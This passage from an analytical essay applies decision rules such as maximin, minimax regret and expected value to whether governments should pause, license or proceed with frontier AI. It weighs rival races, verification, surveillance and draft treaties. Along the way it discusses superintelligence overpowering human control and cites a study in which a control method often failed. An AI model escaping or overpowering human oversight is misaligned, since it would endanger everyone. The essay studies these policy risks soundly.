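Other rules also respond to the larger gains. With Hard at 35 percent, Pause has a higher expected value than License only if the chance of Very hard is above 64 percent, up from 5 percent. The Gilboa–Schmeidler rule previously selected Pause when the chance of Very hard was between 1 and 20 percent. It now selects License, whose lowest expected value is 1,285, against 16 for Pause. Robust satisficing still selects Pause if the lowest acceptable payoff is 0. The result for catastrophe-triggered precaution depends on the version. A rule that bans any credible threat of extinction would still apply, but Gardiner's principle would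 no longer apply, because it requires people to care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum.

The legal scholar Arden Rowell has argued that regulators attend to worst cases and neglect best cases. An official who follows maximin has to neglect best cases, because the rule compares only worst outcomes. Minimax regret avoids this problem, but someone who favored License could make that option win by describing a wonderful enough future, however unlikely.

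The result also depends on how large the benefits are relative to the harm of extinction. If a catastrophe counts as −10,000, as it might for someone who values future generations, License's largest regret rises to 10,000 and minimax regret selects Pause again. In a choice between launching and never launching, the rule selects launching only if success would be worth more than twice what people would have without it. Bostrom's 1,400 years of life are far more than twice the 40 people can expect now, but 60 years would not be enough. In Jones's second model, with risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption and doubled lifespans are not worth enough for the rule to select launching.

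A temporary pause gives up far less than these comparisons suggest. With Bostrom's figures, waiting one year lowers the average person's life expectancy by about 34 years if superintelligence would have been safe without the wait. If it would have killed everyone and a year of research fixes the problem, waiting adds about 1,366 years, so minimax regret favours waiting. If the research fails and developers launch anyway, waiting adds only one year of life.

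## Rivals who do not stop, and catastrophes on the other side

These calculations all assume that a pause stops everyone who could build superintelligence, but a government can stop only the developers within its reach. On September 8, 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause for that reason: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that quoted the remark, argued that it would be foolish not to test what talks with China could achieve.

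Bessent's objection concerns a pause by one country alone. A joint pause in which rivals can check on one another raises different problems.

### Disaster anyway, or a lost race

Suppose a rival will build dangerous AI whatever the government does, and this AI will cause a catastrophe. This adds a fourth state to the common example, in which Proceed, License and Pause all yield −1000.

Maximin no longer ranks the options, because they all have the same worst payoff. Minimax regret still selects Pause, because every option has zero regret in the new state. The same was true when the possible states included an unavoidable asteroid strike.

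Minimax regret seems right here. The government should expect less from a pause, but it has gained no reason to keep building.

Officials who worry about China usually mean something else, which is that the rival would win. Call the added state Race. Proceed and License yield −300 in it, because a close race is dangerous even for the country that stays ahead. Pause yields −1500, because the rival gains decisive power. The regrets are now:

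| | Easy | Hard | Very hard | Race | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1060 | 1000 | 0 | 1060 |
| License | 20 | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 1000 |
| Pause | 80 | 40 | 0 | 1200 | 1200 |

Minimax regret now selects License. Maximin also rejects Pause, but the two rules stop agreeing if losing the race is somewhat less bad:

| Payoff of Pause in Race | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
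| −1500 | Proceed and License tie | License |
| −1200 | Proceed and License tie | Pause |
| −900 | Pause | Pause |

Under maximin, Pause is no longer the best choice once defeat is worse than −1000, the value of an AI catastrophe. Under minimax regret, this happens only when defeat is worse than −1300, because regret measures how much worse Pause does than the best option in Race, and the other options also do badly there.

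The choice therefore depends on whether defeat is worse than catastrophe. If −1000 stands for human extinction, most people would probably rate defeat as less bad, since the losers would survive. In that case, both rules support even a unilateral pause. If it stands for the deaths of many millions, permanent rule by a hostile dictatorship could well be worse.

President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's article on *Pacing the Frontier*. He also dismissed the fears behind the calls for a slowdown, so the remark doesn't show that he considers defeat worse than extinction. Someone who removes "Very hard" from the list will choose License over Pause under minimax regret, however mild defeat would be.

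Expected value requires an estimate of how likely Race is. Suppose the other three states keep the proportions 55, 35 and 10 percent, at which Pause beats License by 53 points. License is 1,200 points better in Race. If *r* is the chance of Race, the two options are equal when

53 × (1 − *r*) = 1200 × *r*, or *r* = about 4 percent.

If defeat counts as −600, the threshold rises to about 15 percent.

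The longer a unilateral pause lasts, the more likely it is to lose a race. In September 2026, the best models with publicly available weights were roughly six to eight months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A three-month pause would use up part of a lead that size, while a two-year pause could easily lose it.

A rival might also slow down when the leader stops. Chinese companies have relied heavily on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), so they would have less to copy if the leader stopped improving. Computing power limits them too. In November Bessent said China was probably many years behind in building its own supply of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, a short pause is less dangerous than his September remark implied.

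### Whether China would join a pause

The public evidence about China's position is mixed. In his September essay in favour of slowing down, Amodei also said that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the world. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Beijing also associated the calls for a slowdown with a "Cold War playbook". China clearly rejected a slowdown meant to preserve an American lead, but these statements are weaker evidence of how it would answer an offer to stop on equal terms.

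Some Chinese specialists have sounded more open. In spring 2026, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who both work on AI governance, joined Senator Sanders's Capitol Hill discussion about risks no country can manage alone. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the state-run China Daily published *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). But cooperation on risks can mean much less than a pause.

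The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit then ended without a formal AI agreement. But both sides agreed to set up the incident channel and hold another dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House described the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits" in a statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

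By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI.

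Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. In the same interview, he said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. The US had tightened its chip restrictions that week, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that chips and export controls remained major disputes.

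None of this commits either country to build more slowly. The incident channel could help with a joint pause, because each side could use it to ask about a suspected violation. But no public offer has yet tested Bessent's prediction that China won't pause.

A government could test whether its rival would stop, at little risk, by making a conditional offer. It would promise to stop if the rival also stopped and accepted inspections, and would continue with licensing until then. If the rival refused, the government would be no further behind in the race than under License, but it would also be no safer in Very hard. The offer is therefore only a partial substitute for a pause.

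Whether a rival would agree to stop depends on how it sees the danger. If both governments believe that whoever builds superintelligence will probably lose control of it, neither wants to win the race, and each needs only enough assurance that the other will stop. If either thinks AI will be easy to control, it may prefer to keep building while the other stops, so inspections have to prevent deliberate cheating.

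### Verification and breakout time

Rivals have tried before to stop without reliable checks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed them in 1961. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect.

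A September 2026 proposal for verifying an AI pause borrows the idea of "breakout time" from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. That deal aimed to ensure that Iran would need at least a year to build a bomb if it started to cheat. For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones, such as AI that could take control from humans or help someone cause a pandemic.

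A limit based on breakout time can be stricter than one based on danger alone. AI systems help researchers build the next generation of systems, so progress may speed up as it approaches the dangerous level. A model that is 80 percent of the way there might be harmless by itself but still leave inspectors too little time to catch a cheater.

A rough formula shows what inspectors would have to control:

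breakout time = *D* / *C*,

where *D* is the computing work still needed to reach dangerous AI and *C* is the amount a cheater could do each year. Halving the number of chips that any organisation may hold doubles the breakout time. A discovery that halves the computing work needed cancels that gain. The proposal would therefore let officials lower the limits after such a discovery, if necessary by ordering developers to delete their strongest models.

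Chips are easier to track than many parts of a nuclear programme. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It produces about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. But companies already own large numbers of AI chips that nobody monitors well, and an agreement would have to cover those too.

The scheme's larger problem is that it may come too late. It aims for a breakout time of at least two to three years, because estimates are so uncertain that a planned three years might turn out to be one. Yet its author thinks AI that can improve itself without human help is only one to two years away at the current pace. The author therefore favours going beyond a pause that leaves existing systems running, and deleting the strongest models, including GPT-6. But nobody can recall models whose weights are already public,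 and Barnett's warning about hidden copies applies to the rest.

A joint pause can have a higher expected value than licensing even if inspections are imperfect. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rival cheats. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the government resumes development and the payoff is −300, the same as for License in Race. If they miss it, the payoff is −1500. With the other states still in the proportions 55, 35 and 10 percent, a joint pause beats licensing if inspectors would catch the cheating more than 82 percent of the time. If Easy's share falls to 45 percent and Very hard's rises to 20, that threshold drops to 47 percent.

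This makes no difference under maximin or minimax regret as long as undetected cheating remains a credible possibility, because the worst payoff of a joint pause is still −1500, the same as for a unilateral one. Both rules do depend on how much harm a cheater could do before discovery. If strict limits on chips kept even a successful cheater to a modest lead, raising the worst payoff to −900, both rules would select the joint pause. A long breakout time can therefore matter even to someone who refuses to estimate how likely cheating is.

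### Surveillance to enforce a pause

Inspections can also become a danger. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute about this at a New York conference in November. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He would exempt narrow systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. He would also let companies keep selling access to existing models and use the time to fix security flaws and make those models more reliable. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

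The best reply is that inspectors can monitor chip factories and large data centres instead of people. Hendrycks wants to stop only the biggest training runs. If a frontier model needs 10,000 or more specialised chips, as Barnett estimates, inspectors can ignore ordinary people's computers.

That reply becomes weaker the longer the pause lasts. The price of computing power has historically halved every two to three years, so even if governments made chips ten times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase within about seven to ten years. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needed. Governments might eventually have to monitor small groups of researchers and restrict the publication of ideas. In an essay on technologies that could destroy civilisation, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones, which officials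 would monitor around the clock. A two-year pause would not need such surveillance, but a permanent one might require much more than inspecting data centres.

Suppose a pause did lead to a worldwide police state, with a payoff of −500 in every state of the world. Maximin would still select Pause, since −500 is better than −1000, but minimax regret would select License. Pause would have a regret of 600 in Easy, while License's largest regret would fall to 500 because a pause would no longer lead to a tolerable outcome in Very hard. Minimax regret rejects Pause once the police state's payoff is below −450, which is a little less than half as bad as the AI catastrophe.

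A unilateral pause needs less international surveillance, because a government has to inspect only its own developers. But it leaves rivals free to continue, so reducing the danger from surveillance increases the danger from rivals.

### A pause that never ends

A temporary pause could also become permanent. Some past moratoriums ended quickly, while others have lasted. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources. But bans on human cloning remain, and it is unclear whether governments will ever lift them. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany introduced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a plan to close every plant. Strict rules can have a similar effect without a formal ban. American nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, although building new plants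 is legal.

A pause on AI might last for similar reasons. If the law required proof of safety, developers might never be able to provide it. People who fear losing their jobs would also want to keep the pause in place. If the pause never ended, people would never get the benefits of advanced AI.

Grace thinks AI development would probably resume after a pause, because people would remember what AI could do for them. The comparison with cloning partly supports her, since few companies or governments lose much money from a ban on human cloning, whereas a pause on frontier AI would leave some of the world's richest companies wanting the pause to end. Germany's exit from nuclear power is less reassuring, because nuclear power also had obvious uses and large companies behind it.

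The fear of a permanent pause also conflicts with the fear of rivals. If governments can't stop rivals from building AI, a pause is unlikely to last for centuries, because one of those rivals will eventually end it. A permanent pause is plausible only if some authority can hold back every country for a very long time. A critic can raise both fears as separate possibilities, but should not count both as likely results of the same pause.

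Even a permanent pause would be better than extinction, though it could still be the worse choice for someone who considers extinction very unlikely.

### A sudden jump when the pause ends

Progress could be very rapid after a pause ends, because companies might gain access to much more computing power while they waited. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, the same budget buys four times as much after five years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that, for image-recognition systems, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given result roughly every nine months. If algorithms for frontier AI improved that fast throughout a five-year pause, reaching the same result would take about a hundredth of the computing power. Together, the two trends would let developers use the equivalent of about 400 times as much computing power when the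 pause ended.

A sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause could be more dangerous than gradual progress, since people would have no time to study the intermediate models. The prospect of such a jump could also make governments reluctant to lift the pause.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. If it also stopped research into better algorithms, the same assumptions would give a fourfold increase instead of a 400-fold one. But stopping that research requires restrictions on research and publication as well as on data centres. A joint pause has an advantage over a unilateral one, in which rivals would keep improving their algorithms and developers in the paused country could adopt the results when they restarted.

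Governments could also end a pause gradually by replacing it with a cap that rises each year. If the permitted computing power doubled annually, developers would need two years to use up a fourfold increase and almost nine years to use up a 400-fold one. This answers the objection well as long as every major country keeps to the cap, but competing countries would each be tempted to raise it faster.

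### Other catastrophes that AI might prevent

Humanity also faces dangers that more capable AI could reduce, such as pandemics. We can represent this in the common example by replacing Race with a state in which a pandemic breaks out that only better AI could stop. In that state, Proceed and License yield 50, and Pause yields −1000.

All three options now have a worst payoff of −1000, so maximin gives no answer. Minimax regret selects License, because its largest regret is 1,000 and Pause's is 1,050. If AI helped a little less, so that Proceed and License yielded −50 in one unlikely state, the same rule would select Pause. That 100-point change would decide between two policies that could each end in a catastrophe.

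Under expected value, the two dangers offset each other. Write *q* for the chance of Very hard and *a* for the chance of a pandemic that only better AI could stop, and keep Hard at 35 percent. With a payoff of 50 for License in the pandemic, Pause is the better choice when

*q* > 5 percent + 0.93 × *a*.

If the chance of such a pandemic is 0.1 percent a year, a five-year pause raises the threshold from 5 to about 5.5 percent. A century-long pause would raise it to about 14 percent. The danger from other catastrophes is therefore a serious objection to a permanent halt but only a modest one to a short pause.

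The calculation probably favours AI too much. More capable models could also help someone design a pandemic, so building them might raise *a* instead of lowering it. A pause with Hendrycks's exemptions would let work on narrow systems for biology continue. Opponents of a pause have to show that general-purpose frontier AI would prevent more disasters than it caused, and that narrower systems couldn't prevent most of the same disasters.

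### Whether safety measures make the eventual failure worse

A more unusual objection is that making AI safer could lead to a greater disaster. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher and she would then fall from a more dangerous height.

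Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will eventually occur.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will probably be more powerful when it happens.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss an argument that concludes people shouldn't make AI safer. They count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion almost nobody accepts, and ask which premise is wrong.

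Safety measures that replace a certain failure with a possible one can still increase the expected number of deaths. Suppose that without safety measures, AI will fail early and kill 20,000 people. With them, it will either never fail or fail later and kill 5 million. The measures then reduce expected deaths only if the chance of the later failure is below 0.4 percent.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the optimistic reply that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Safety depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. Removing the last small part of a risk is much harder than removing the first part, while causing damage requires no such precision. And even if AI improved people's defences as fast as it increased the danger, the defences would sometimes fall behind by chance. These are good reasons to expect failures, though they don't show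 that failure is certain.

A better reply is that AI companies, unlike a climber who goes home with broken bones, might continue after a disaster that killed 20,000 people. Without safety measures, they could then cause the larger disaster as well. Cappelen and colleagues call this kind of reply "holism" because it is based on all the consequences of a policy, not only the first failure. The original argument works only if a small disaster would persuade people to stop or become much more careful, and nobody can be sure that it would.

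The story also leaves out the option of telling the climber to come down. Licensing resembles the chalk, because it helps development continue to more dangerous heights, and a temporary pause resembles a rest before climbing higher. A permanent halt would keep the climber where she is. Someone who accepted the premises would have a reason to oppose licensing and temporary pauses, but a stronger reason to halt development permanently if that were possible.

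### Choosing when every option could end in disaster

It is reasonable to rank extinction as worse than dictatorship, because extinction is permanent, while every dictatorship so far has ended or could still end. If a pause ruled out extinction and risked only defeat or oppression, maximin would favor the pause. But a rival's AI or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone even during a pause. The worst outcome is then the same under every option, so ranking the disasters doesn't help us choose between them.

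The remaining question is which option is least likely to end in disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that every disaster counts as −1000 and that other gains and losses are small by comparison. Licensing has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. A unilateral pause has a 15 percent chance of losing the race and a 1 percent chance of leaving people without the AI they need to stop a pandemic. That totals 16 percent, so licensing is safer in this example.

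Suppose the government can get a joint pause, the rival has a 15 percent chance of cheating, and inspectors would miss one cheater in five. The chance of losing the race falls to 3 percent and the total to 4 percent. The joint pause is then safer than licensing, even though a unilateral pause was more dangerous. Officials could reach the same conclusion without exact figures if they agreed that a dangerous model passing its tests was more likely than a rival cheating undetected or a pandemic that only better AI could stop.

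## Calls for a halt or a ban, and the rules behind them

Two public appeals and two draft treaties make the best-known case for stopping frontier AI development. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published both appeals, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a draft treaty to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains the text. Four MIRI researchers developed another version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

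| | What would stop | For how long | What would lift the ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No set condition, but companies would agree on safety rules in the meantime | Voluntary but verifiable, with a government moratorium if companies didn't act quickly |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | No fixed end | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Not specified |
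| Yudkowsky–Soares treaty | Training above 10²⁴ computing operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Unlimited | Not specified | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes |
| MIRI researchers' agreement | The same | Possibly decades | Suggested conditions include years of success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse | The same, led by the United States and China |

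### The six-month pause of 2023

The institute published its letter when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. It wanted companies to use the pause to write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A model's developer would have to prove it safe, rather than critics having to prove it dangerous, which makes this a form of catastrophe-triggered precaution with a demanding standard of proof.

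Requiring developers to prove safety gives no reason to pause for six months in particular, and the pause could end before they have the proof. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute accepted that the necessary reforms would take longer than six months, but hoped that a short pause would build political support for them. It also argued that other countries couldn't catch up in that time.

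More than 31,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, but the companies did not pause. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, a level that GPT-4 was the first to reach. The Future of Life Institute also changed its approach. In October 2023 it joined the advocacy group Encode Justice in a letter about licensing AI, and two years later it called for a ban that would end when certain conditions were met rather than on a set date.

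### The 2025 statement and the burden of proof

The one-sentence 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right. The institute now counts more than 134,000 signatures.

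This is also catastrophe-triggered precaution. In Manson's terms, the harms that count range from lost jobs and freedoms to extinction, the evidence is that many experts are worried, and the action is a ban. If scientists remain divided, the ban stays, so developers bear the burden of proof. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, similarly urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

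The institute's standard doesn't require certainty, because scientists can reach a broad consensus while some doubt remains. But a large minority of worried experts could keep the ban in place. In this respect the standard resembles the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule. Large enough benefits can outweigh the danger under that rule, but they wouldn't help to meet the statement's scientific condition, which concerns only safety and control.

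The condition about public support has a different basis. Someone could accept that superintelligence was safe and still object, as Häggström does, to companies building it against most people's wishes. In the institute's own polling, 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo, according to *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, has said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. If that figure comes from the same poll, it seems to count everyone who didn't choose the status quo, including people with no firm view.

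World leaders at the UN called for restraint in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on the institute's behalf but said the situation was urgent and required practical solutions. The draft treaties are much more specific about what those solutions might be.

### How the treaties would work

Both treaties limit training mainly by controlling chips. They cap training at 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for leading open models in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1. Countries would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Companies could keep using existing models, and inspectors could approve exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

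Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring begins, and about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. But better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. After two more years of such progress, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 12 weeks. Both treaties therefore also restrict research into better algorithms.

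The treaties differ over who would be in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a 15-member council, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, that would decide most questions by majority vote. The MIRI researchers would start with a council of the United States and China, which would have to agree on every decision. The two leading countries would find this treaty easier to accept, but either could block a decision to tighten or relax the limits.

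In the Yudkowsky–Soares version, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Governments would offer asylum to people who reported violations. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, countries could sabotage or bomb facilities used in attempts to build superintelligence, including those in countries that had never signed.

### When disaster seems almost certain

Countries that signed the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose would declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". Anyone who is nearly sure of that can rely on expected value, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't need a special rule for uncertainty.

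If the chance of Very hard is 95 percent, Hard 2 percent and Easy 3 percent, then in the common example License has an expected value of about −946 and Pause has 1. License would have the higher expected value only if its gains in Easy and Hard were more than 260 times as large. The argument's weakness is that it persuades only people who have similar estimates.

Yudkowsky and Soares use precaution to decide how much to ban. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, so their treaty prohibits any work that brings it materially closer. The MIRI researchers similarly set their training limit low because a limit that was too high could be disastrous. They are comparing the harm from setting the limit too high with the harm from setting it too low, much as one would under minimax regret.

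### When one chance in ten is too many

The MIRI researchers also address less pessimistic people. They write that a "10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", and point out that societies take strict precautions, as in the nuclear industry, against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

Under this argument, the government first rejects any option whose chance of catastrophe is above a set limit, then chooses among the rest in some other way, such as by expected value. If the limit is 1 percent and the chance of Very hard is 5 percent, License fails and the government must pause. If the chance of Very hard is 0.5 percent, License passes, and it has the higher expected value when the chance of Hard is 35 percent.

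Maximin would select Pause in both cases. A risk limit, like the thresholds that trigger precaution, does not require an exact probability, but it does require at least a rough one.

A risk limit also differs from expected value because larger benefits never make a forbidden risk acceptable. Even in the earlier example with very large gains, a 1 percent limit would rule out License if the chance of Very hard were 2 percent. Some people will see that as the point of a limit, but such a limit would also forbid the risky heart operation in Bostrom's comparison.

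The rule cannot guide a choice if every option exceeds the limit. In the earlier comparison of disasters, a 1 percent limit would exclude even the joint pause. The MIRI researchers recognise that leaders could face a similar problem if a treaty were failing. Leaders might then have to compare the risk that a secret project would build superintelligence with the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. The researchers also recommend weighing the likelihood and size of the risks and benefits when deciding how long a halt should last, which is closer to expected value than to a fixed limit.

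### What a government would need to know before signing

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a way to check whether decision-makers understand a decision well enough to be accountable for it. As a difficult test, they sketch an analysis of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, looking at the treaty from the position of the heads of government who would have to sign it. They do not complete the analysis.

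They list two possible errors:

- If governments wrongly refuse to sign and keep developing frontier AI, humanity could become extinct.
- If governments wrongly halt development, their countries lose AI's economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits. They might also fall behind countries that don't sign or don't comply.

Barrett and colleagues don't estimate how likely either error is, but they do consider whether governments could correct them, noting that a country could withdraw from the treaty or sign it later. Signing later is possible only if the catastrophe hasn't happened yet. The Yudkowsky–Soares treaty also restricts withdrawal, requiring a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Other countries could still attack its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence.

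The paper divides the book's argument into four claims:

1. Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
2. Such a system wouldn't have goals compatible with human survival.
3. It would be able to overpower human control.
4. People couldn't recover from the first fatal failure.

All four have to be true. Someone who thought each was 90 percent likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all four at about 66 percent. That is still far above the 5 percent at which Pause overtakes License in the common example.

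However, a government could accept all four claims and still have reason not to sign. Barrett and colleagues write that the decision also requires two claims that the book argues "far less fully": that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. A leader who expects superintelligence in 20 years, for example, might prefer to spend five years developing better inspections.

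They also find that the book defines the choice too narrowly. It leaves out measures that one country could take alone and catastrophes that less capable AI could cause, such as a pandemic started by someone misusing it. It also assumes that developers will keep using current training methods, although some researchers are working on others that may be safer.

Evidence is also a problem. Engineers can test an existing system or compare a new reactor design with earlier ones, but nobody can do either with superintelligence, so the case has to rely on theory and analogy. Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could fully answer all the serious objections to it. They recommend that when so little is known, decision-makers look for choices that increase understanding, such as gradual deployment. But if the fourth claim is true, gradual steps are safe only if none of them produces a system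 that could cause the fatal failure.

### What a ban would cover

Tegmark defended the 2025 statement in a debate with Dean Ball, who opposed it (transcript in Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Ball's first objection was that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would probably cover systems people want. He gave the example of a system that had solved the main open problems in mathematics, sped up science and reasoned about law better than any lawyer. He expected such a system by about 2030 and saw nothing inherently dangerous in it.

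The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, as Cappelletti reports. Ball's imagined system might meet the first criterion but not the second. The Yudkowsky–Soares treaty uses only a version of the second, but it also limits computing power, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The limit makes the rule clearer, but it would also stop harmless models.

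Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could list unacceptable outcomes, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government, and require companies to show that their systems wouldn't cause them. He said the statement was deliberately vague because its purpose was to create the political will for experts to work out the details.

Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system, not a ban. That is fair, but a licensing system works like a ban as long as no company can meet its standard. Tegmark expects that, for now, no company could meet the standard for superintelligence, while most other AI tools could go ahead.

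### The comparison with drug approval

Tegmark wanted independent experts to judge safety, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines. A drug company has to measure a treatment's benefits and side effects in clinical trials, and experts with no financial stake decide whether the treatment does more good than harm. Tegmark argued that this system also encourages innovation, because the first company to meet the standard can make a lot of money.

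He cited thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, and wrongly said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The FDA had refused to approve the drug, and most of the roughly 10,000 affected babies were born in other countries. The correct history supports his case for approval before sale better than his version does.

If experts compare benefits with harms, the rule also becomes something close to expected value, with the burden of proof on the developer. The experts could approve a somewhat dangerous system if its benefits were large enough, which the statement's requirement of safety and control doesn't clearly allow.

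Ball agreed that companies should test drugs before giving them to people, but thought the FDA showed how such systems go wrong. The FDA's system developed on the assumption that a disease is much the same in everyone, so its trials measure average results across large groups. Researchers now know that cancers, for example, differ from one patient to another and often need personalised treatment. The old approach is hard to change because many organisations depend on it. Ball feared that an AI regulator could similarly write today's mistaken assumptions into law, which could make AI less safe as well as less useful.

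He also doubted that a regulator would keep to catastrophic risks. He wouldn't worry much about the results if the nine Supreme Court justices voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. But he thought a real regulator would face pressure from people whose jobs or businesses AI threatened, and might block a beneficial model to protect them. Tegmark acknowledged that people had signed the statement for many reasons, including jobs and religious belief. He said he would be happy to start with a single requirement, a good quantitative case that a system wouldn't overthrow the government.

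Ball preferred to rely mainly on the courts, which can make companies pay for the harm they cause. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball conceded that liability doesn't work for the most extreme risks and suggested targeted controls, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. Those checks could help prevent an engineered pandemic, but they wouldn't do much to stop an AI system from escaping human control in other ways.

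Tegmark and Ball each put the burden of proof on the other side, and the side that bears it usually loses when evidence is scarce. Tegmark wanted developers to show that their systems were safe, while Ball wanted supporters of a new regulator to show that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

They also disagreed about the danger. Ball put the chance that AI would take over and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. Tegmark thought the chance of losing control without regulation was above 90 percent. He cited a study he had written with MIT students, in which one popular method of controlling superintelligence failed 92 percent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. With Ball's figure, a catastrophe in the common example would have to count as about −800,000 instead of −1000 before Pause had a higher expected value than Proceed. With Tegmark's figure, Pause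 has a much higher expected value even at −1000, so either of them could defend his position by expected value alone.

### What people can learn by building

Ball's other main argument was that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Safety standards usually follow experience, and he thought standards written in advance tend to be unrealistic and burdensome. If he is right, a complete ban could prevent scientists from ever reaching the consensus that would lift it.

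Tegmark agreed that people had learned by trial and error with fire and cars, adding fire codes and seat belts after accidents. But he argued that some technologies are too powerful for that approach. No government lets people buy hydrogen bombs and waits for a disaster before regulating them. He also compared self-improving AI to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which biologists may carry out only in special laboratories and with prior approval.

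The value of an experiment depends partly on how likely it is to cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. In the earlier example of a short halt, learning the true state raised the expected value from 19 to 69, before subtracting the cost of the halt. If an experiment revealed as much but had a chance *e* of causing a catastrophe, it would be worth doing when

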